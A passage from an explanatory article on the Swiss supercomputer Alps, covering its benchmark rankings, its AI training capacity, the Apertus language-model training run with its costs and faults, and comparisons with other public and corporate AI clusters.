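Alps drew 7,124 kilowatts during the test, which works out to 61.0 gigaflop/s per watt. Nine of the top ten machines on the June 2026 list have a power figure, and of these only HPC7 (65.4) and JUPITER (63.3) were more efficient. El Capitan was close behind Alps at 60.9, and Fugaku, which dates from 2020, reached 14.8.

The Green500 ranks the TOP500 machines by this measure, and Alps is not in its top ten. In June 2026, the tenth-placed system reached 66.3 gigaflop/s per watt. The winner, the French system KAIROS, reached 73.3 with the same type of superchip as Alps, but it has only 64 of them and is 445th in the TOP500. According to TOP500, efficiency tends to fall slightly as a machine grows, which gives small systems an advantage over large ones of the same design.

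Size is probably only part of the explanation. The Green500 table also lists each machine's speed and power, and for several machines, dividing speed by power does not give the listed efficiency. KAIROS comes to about 66 gigaflop/s per watt instead of 73.3, and Helios, a Polish machine with the same HPE blades as Alps, to about 60 instead of 66.9. The Green500 accepts a separate run that the owner has tuned for low power consumption, usually by lowering the clock speed, which would account for the difference. On the ordinary run, Helios is no more efficient than Alps, so the gap between them on the Green500 seems to reflect how their owners ran the test more than the quality of the hardware.

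### A test closer to real simulations

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) also solves a system of equations, but a sparse one in which each unknown depends only on its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Weather models and many engineering programs have this structure. The processor does only a few operations on each number before fetching the next, so memory speed matters far more than arithmetic speed.

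All machines score much lower on HPCG than on HPL. In TOP500's HPCG table for June 2026, Alps is ninth with 3.67 petaflop/s, 0.8% of its HPL speed. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, is next to Alps in the TOP500 and almost as fast on HPL, but it is 4.4 times as fast on HPCG, where it comes third. Each of Fugaku's 158,976 modest processors has its own fast memory of about 1,000 GB/s. Their combined memory speed is nearly four times that of Alps's 10,400 Hoppers, which makes Fugaku the stronger machine for programs limited by memory.

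Alps has a low HPCG score even for its type of hardware. The score works out to 0.35 teraflop/s for each of its 10,400 superchips. The seven other GH200 machines in the first 100 places of the table reached between 0.43 and 0.65 per superchip, which would have put Alps between fifth and eighth. CSCS may have run HPCG on only part of the machine, or before it had tuned the software. The table can't be used to check this, because it appears to repeat the core counts from the main list. Either way, 3.67 petaflop/s is probably a lower limit for what Alps can do.

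Hangang entered the HPCG ranking in eighth place in November 2026, with 18% fewer superchips than Alps used for HPL. Its network is twice as fast per GPU as that of Alps, which may have helped. Hangang's entry will have moved Alps down to tenth, unless CSCS submitted a new result.

Absences also affect the HPCG ranking, but in the opposite direction. JUPITER had not submitted an HPCG result by June 2026, and HPC6 and Microsoft's Eagle are not in the table either. JUPITER has more than twice as many superchips as Alps and would almost certainly have finished ahead of it. Alps is missing from the top ten on HPL-MxP, a variant of HPL that does most of its arithmetic at lower precision. At JUPITER's speed per superchip, Alps would reach about 3.5 exaflop/s, enough for seventh place in June 2026, so CSCS has probably not submitted a result.

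### Where the new hardware goes

The edition of 16 November 2026 contained only 27 new systems, 5.4% of the list and the fewest in its history, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The top ten were the same as in June. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% to 19.57 exaflop/s. It had risen by 25% in the previous six months, mostly because of LineShine and HPC7. The speed needed to enter the top 50 still rose by 12%, and the speed needed to enter the list rose by 7%. The highest-ranked new system, Hangang in twelfth place, uses the same model of superchip that CSCS had installed more than two years earlier.

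According to Inside IT, the organisers say the list has changed little because much of the new hardware now goes into "AI factories", data centres for training and running AI models, whose owners mostly do not enter the TOP500. This is plausible, and would mean that new large computers are being built without appearing on the list. The list cannot confirm it, however, because it includes only submitted machines. Eagle, in seventh place, is the only cloud company's machine in the top ten.

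The missing machines are large enough to change the ranking. AI companies have operated clusters of around 100,000 Hopper GPUs since 2024. At the 42 teraflop/s per GPU that Alps achieves, one of these would reach 4.2 exaflop/s, almost twice LineShine's score. A cluster of that size would lose some speed, but even a third of 4.2 exaflop/s would be enough for third place. Tenth place on the TOP500 therefore means tenth among the machines whose owners took part. Most of these owners are research centres, public agencies and industrial firms.

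Companies also have less and less reason to take part, because newer AI chips are not built for FP64. The Japanese company SoftBank's CHIE-4 was 21st in June 2026. If the list counts B200 cores in the same way as GH200 cores, the machine has about 4,090 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, the generation after Hopper. That works out to 33 teraflop/s per GPU on HPL, a fifth less than each superchip in Alps reached. CHIE-4 was 24 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL and came seventh, whereas JUPITER, which has Hopper GPUs, was only eight times as fast.

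## How much AI training Alps can do, and how it compares with other public machines

AI training rarely needs FP64, so Alps's TOP500 rank gives little idea of how well it can train a model. Its BF16 speed is a better starting point. Nvidia rates a Hopper GPU at about 0.99 petaflop/s in this format, so Alps's 10,752 GPUs give 10.6 exaflop/s. Raffi and colleagues use the same figure, and CSCS rounds it down to 10.

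This is 24 times the HPL score, mostly because a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers is far smaller than one for 64-bit numbers, so Nvidia can fit many more of them on a GPU. Each number also takes only a quarter of the memory. In theory, a superchip is about 18 times as fast in BF16 as in FP64. The rest of the gap exists because the BF16 figure is a theoretical maximum for all the superchips, while the HPL score was measured on 10,400 of them. If every Hopper ran at the 612 teraflop/s that Khalilov's team measured on one, the whole machine would reach 6.6 exaflop/s, before any losses in communication.

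Manufacturers often advertise much higher figures. NVIDIA says JUPITER, a German machine with the same superchips as Alps, delivers up to 90 exaflops of "AI performance", but Raffi and colleagues put it at 23.3 exaflops in BF16. The roughly fourfold difference is consistent with NVIDIA counting operations on 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rated speed, and including a feature that skips zeros, which doubles it again. Alps would reach about 41 exaflops by the same count.

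Little of this extra speed is available in practice. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train the smaller version of Apertus with 8-bit numbers. Throughput rose by 26%, but after 300 billion tokens (word fragments) the model's error had grown so much that the team went back to BF16.

### The 2021 announcement

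In April 2021 CSCS announced that Alps was "expected to be the world's most powerful AI-capable supercomputer". Harris, in *NVIDIA’s New CPU to ‘Grace’ World’s Most Powerful AI-Capable Supercomputer*, made the same claim without the word "expected". Both also said that Alps would train GPT-3 in two days, seven times faster than Nvidia's supercomputer Selene.

GPT-3 was OpenAI's large language model of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token: two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the parameter. The calculation is:

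- 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations
- 3.15 × 10²³ operations ÷ 172,800 seconds = 1.8 exaflop/s
- 1.8 ÷ 10.6 = 17% of the BF16 peak

A well-tuned training run reaches 30% or more, so the promise of two days was cautious for the full machine. The comparison with Selene also holds up. Nvidia's figure of 2.8 "AI exaflops" for Selene appears to include the zero-skipping feature, and with that feature included, Alps has 21 exaflops, 7.6 times as many.

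The "most powerful" claim depended on this way of counting. Alps would have outperformed the American machine Frontier, which opened in 2022, on Nvidia's count but not in plain BF16. Frontier has about 14.7 exaflop/s in BF16, and its AMD chips lack the zero-skipping feature.

By 2024 the claim no longer held on either count. Aurora, another American machine, was well ahead, and companies had far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing capacity of 103,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2023, just before CSCS began installing the superchips. Alps is equivalent to about 10,752 H100s, because the Hopper GPUs in its superchips have the same BF16 rating. At the inauguration, ETH Zurich's *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024) called it only "one of the fastest computers in the world".

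### Training Apertus

Alps had its first large test as an AI machine in 2025, when ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS trained Apertus, a fully open language model. Fully open means that the developers published the training data and code as well as the model's parameters. Apertus has versions with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. Training the larger version used 2,048 to 4,096 superchips at a time and took more than six million GPU-hours over about three months, an average of about 2,800 superchips.

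Storage caused much of the early trouble. The training text filled 63 terabytes on the disk system that all of Alps shares, and other users' jobs slowed access to it. Coles and colleagues describe how the team moved the text to solid-state storage, which handles many small reads better, and kept the disks for checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can resume after a crash. Crashes were likely every few hours, so the software saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale. The storage problems returned when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter version, because a smaller model processes text faster and so reads more data per second, even on fewer nodes.

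Other faults were in the system software. A feature of Nvidia's driver flooded some CPU cores with interrupts when it moved frequently used data from Grace's memory to Hopper's. CSCS switched it off until a corrected driver was available. A Linux bug also kept crashing nodes during long runs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it, so the engineers worked around it in the driver. A faulty Nvidia compiler library crashed almost every large job at the start, but it was harder to find because it seldom failed in small tests.

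Short control messages got stuck behind bulk data on the network because the communication software put them in the wrong priority class. CSCS and its industry partners traced the fault, and the public version of the software now includes the fix. The team also combined many small exchanges between GPUs into fewer large ones, since each exchange has a fixed delay regardless of its size.

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a superchip on Alps may draw only 660 watts, although its CPU and GPU could together use 1,000. AI training depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, so the Apertus team's final improvement was to use an Nvidia setting that shifts power from the GPU's memory to its cores.

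Before the repairs, a run on 2,048 superchips had widely varying throughput and often had to restart. Afterwards its throughput was nearly constant, with small regular dips when the software cleared its memory or saved a checkpoint. Coles and colleagues show this in charts but don't give averages, so the percentage gain is hard to estimate. In the final scaling tests, 4,096 superchips processed 723 tokens per second each, or about three million in total. This was about 102 times the throughput of 32 superchips, compared with 128 times under perfect scaling.

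### Utilisation and price

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a training run actually uses. For Apertus, it follows from the size of the model and the GPU-hours:

- 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 6 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.99 petaflop/s = 21.4 × 10²⁴ operations at peak speed
- 6.3 ÷ 21.4 = 29%

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a slightly higher number of operations, 6.74 × 10²⁴, which raises the utilisation to 32%. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens of a text with each other. The rule of six operations leaves out this step. Their script counts every pair of tokens, although the model only has to compare each token with those before it. The true number is therefore probably between the two estimates.

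*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained it on H100 GPUs that could each draw 700 watts, more than Alps allows for a GPU and CPU together, so Alps's lower power limit explains part of the gap. About 30% is a respectable result for a centre's first training run of this size.

The six million GPU-hours exclude crashes, restarts and the slow early phase. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the training would take 90 days on 4,096 superchips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At 723 tokens per second, the computation alone would take 59 days, so they allow about a month for everything else. Utilisation over the full 90 days would be 20 to 21%.

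At the CHF 0.37 to 0.61 per GPU-hour calculated earlier, the run cost CHF 2.2 to 3.7 million, or CHF 3.3 to 5.4 million with overheads. These figures exclude the researchers' salaries, the trial runs and the smaller model, and they depend on the uncertain purchase price of Alps. Electricity is a modest part of the cost. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the superchips would use 5 gigawatt-hours in the 90 days, which would cost CHF 0.6 to 1.2 million at the prices CSCS may have paid in 2025.

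The Apertus run also allows a more realistic check of the promise that Alps could train GPT-3 in two days. At the same speed per superchip, that would take about 6,000 superchips, and the whole machine could do it in about 27 hours if it scaled equally well.

### Why AI does not get the whole machine

The AI vCluster also had about 6,000 superchips while Apertus was in training, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues. That is 56% of the superchips in Alps, and together they provide 5.9 exaflop/s in BF16. The rest served other sciences. The weather forecast has its own A100 nodes, but climate research can need most of the superchips.

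Klocke and colleagues, for example, used 8,192 superchips on Alps to simulate the atmosphere, land, oceans and carbon cycle of the whole Earth on a grid with a spacing of 1.25 kilometres. They simulated 92 days of climate per day of computing. Apertus used up to 4,096 superchips, so the two could not run at full size at the same time: together they would need 12,288, more than Alps has.

Coles and colleagues list such conflicts among the reasons the Apertus schedule was hard to predict. They cite work for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing applications, and a storm that interrupted the lake-water cooling. CSCS reduced the AI share when other urgent work occupied most of the machine, and increased it again to meet the release deadline.

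AI projects can also affect other users through the shared internet connection. When researchers checked whether the owners of many websites had opted out of AI training, the traffic looked like an attack and internet providers raised the alarm. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, scientists in unrelated projects would also have lost access to outside services.

Alps has little spare computing time for AI. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Schulthess said that Alps had been fully loaded practically from the start. Demand for a new machine normally takes several years to fill it, until around the middle of its life. He attributed the difference to the AI boom and especially to Apertus. "Fully loaded" presumably means that jobs occupy nearly all the nodes, not that the chips run at peak speed, so a superchip training Apertus at 30%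 utilisation would count as fully occupied.

If CSCS used all of Alps for AI for a year, the 94.2 million GPU-hours would be enough for 11 to 16 training runs like that of the larger Apertus model, depending on overheads. The 6,000 superchips of the AI vCluster would be enough for six to nine. Both estimates exclude the experiments researchers need to do before committing to a large run.

### Other public machines

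Companies operate three of the machines ahead of Alps in the TOP500: Microsoft's Eagle and Eni's HPC6 and HPC7. Without them, Alps would rank seventh on HPL. The table below ranks public machines by BF16 speed instead.

| Machine | Operator | Main chips | BF16 (exaflop/s) | HPL (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44 | 1,809 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 63,744 Intel Max | 32–53 | 1,012 |
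| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23.3 | 1,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 14.7 | 1,353 |
| Alps | CSCS, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10.6 | 434.9 |
| Hangang | KISTI, South Korea | 8,496 Nvidia GH200 | 8.4 | 342.6 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5.4 | 216.5 |
| LUMI | CSC, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 4.6 | 380 |
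| Leonardo | CINECA, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 4.3 | 241.2 |
| Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | 158,976 Fujitsu A64FX | 2.1 (FP16) | 442.0 |
| LineShine | NSCS, China | 45,360 LX2 CPUs | unknown | 2,198 |

The BF16 speeds of Alps, JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo come from Raffi and colleagues. The other speeds are the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's rating for each chip. For El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier and LineShine, the number of chips is derived from the core counts published by TOP500 (2026). Aurora has a range because Intel's rating gives 53 exaflop/s, while the Rpeak on the TOP500 list implies a clock speed about 40% lower.

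Alps rises from seventh to fifth or sixth. It overtakes Fugaku, whose processors date from before the AI boom. LineShine is harder to place because it has no GPUs and its BF16 speed is not known. It reached 7.9 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, more than twice the 3.5 estimated for Alps, so it is probably still ahead. Among the company machines, Eagle (14.3 exaflop/s) and HPC7 (13.5) stay ahead of Alps, while HPC6 (5.1) falls behind it.

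Alps does better by this measure because its chips are designed more for AI. Frontier uses the MI250X, which AMD designed mainly for FP64, so it is three times as fast as Alps on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast in BF16. LUMI, which uses the same chip, reaches 87% of Alps's speed on HPL but only 43% in BF16.

However, theoretical speeds exaggerate the difference between old and new chips. Raffi and colleagues found that JUPITER trained about twice as fast as Leonardo with the same number of GPUs, although JUPITER's GPUs have 3.2 times the BF16 rating. Faster chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for the network. JUPITER and Alps were about equally fast per GPU, so JUPITER's advantage over Alps comes from having 2.2 times as many GPUs. JUPITER remains the most powerful supercomputer in Europe, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

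Hangang is closest to Alps in design, with the same HPE blades and about four fifths as many superchips. Isambard-AI is about half as large as Alps, but it is mainly used for AI research, and its 5.4 exaflop/s nearly match the 5.9 that Alps's AI vCluster had in 2025. El Capitan is at the top of the table, but it mainly serves the American nuclear weapons programme, so its rank is a poor guide to how much computing time is open to AI researchers.

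### Company clusters

Company clusters are much larger than Alps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, of which Alps is about 0.07%. Its share has probably shrunk since. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the capacity added each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, roughly a thousand times the capacity of Alps.

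OpenAI's growth shows how quickly a public machine falls behind:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (H100 equivalents) | Alps as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 10.4% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 0.6% |

The share for 2023 is hypothetical because the superchips were not yet in place. The figures also include the many chips that companies use to answer users' requests rather than to train models, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI capacity does not go to the developers of the most advanced models. Even so, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could supply the six million GPU-hours of the Apertus run in about three and a half hours.
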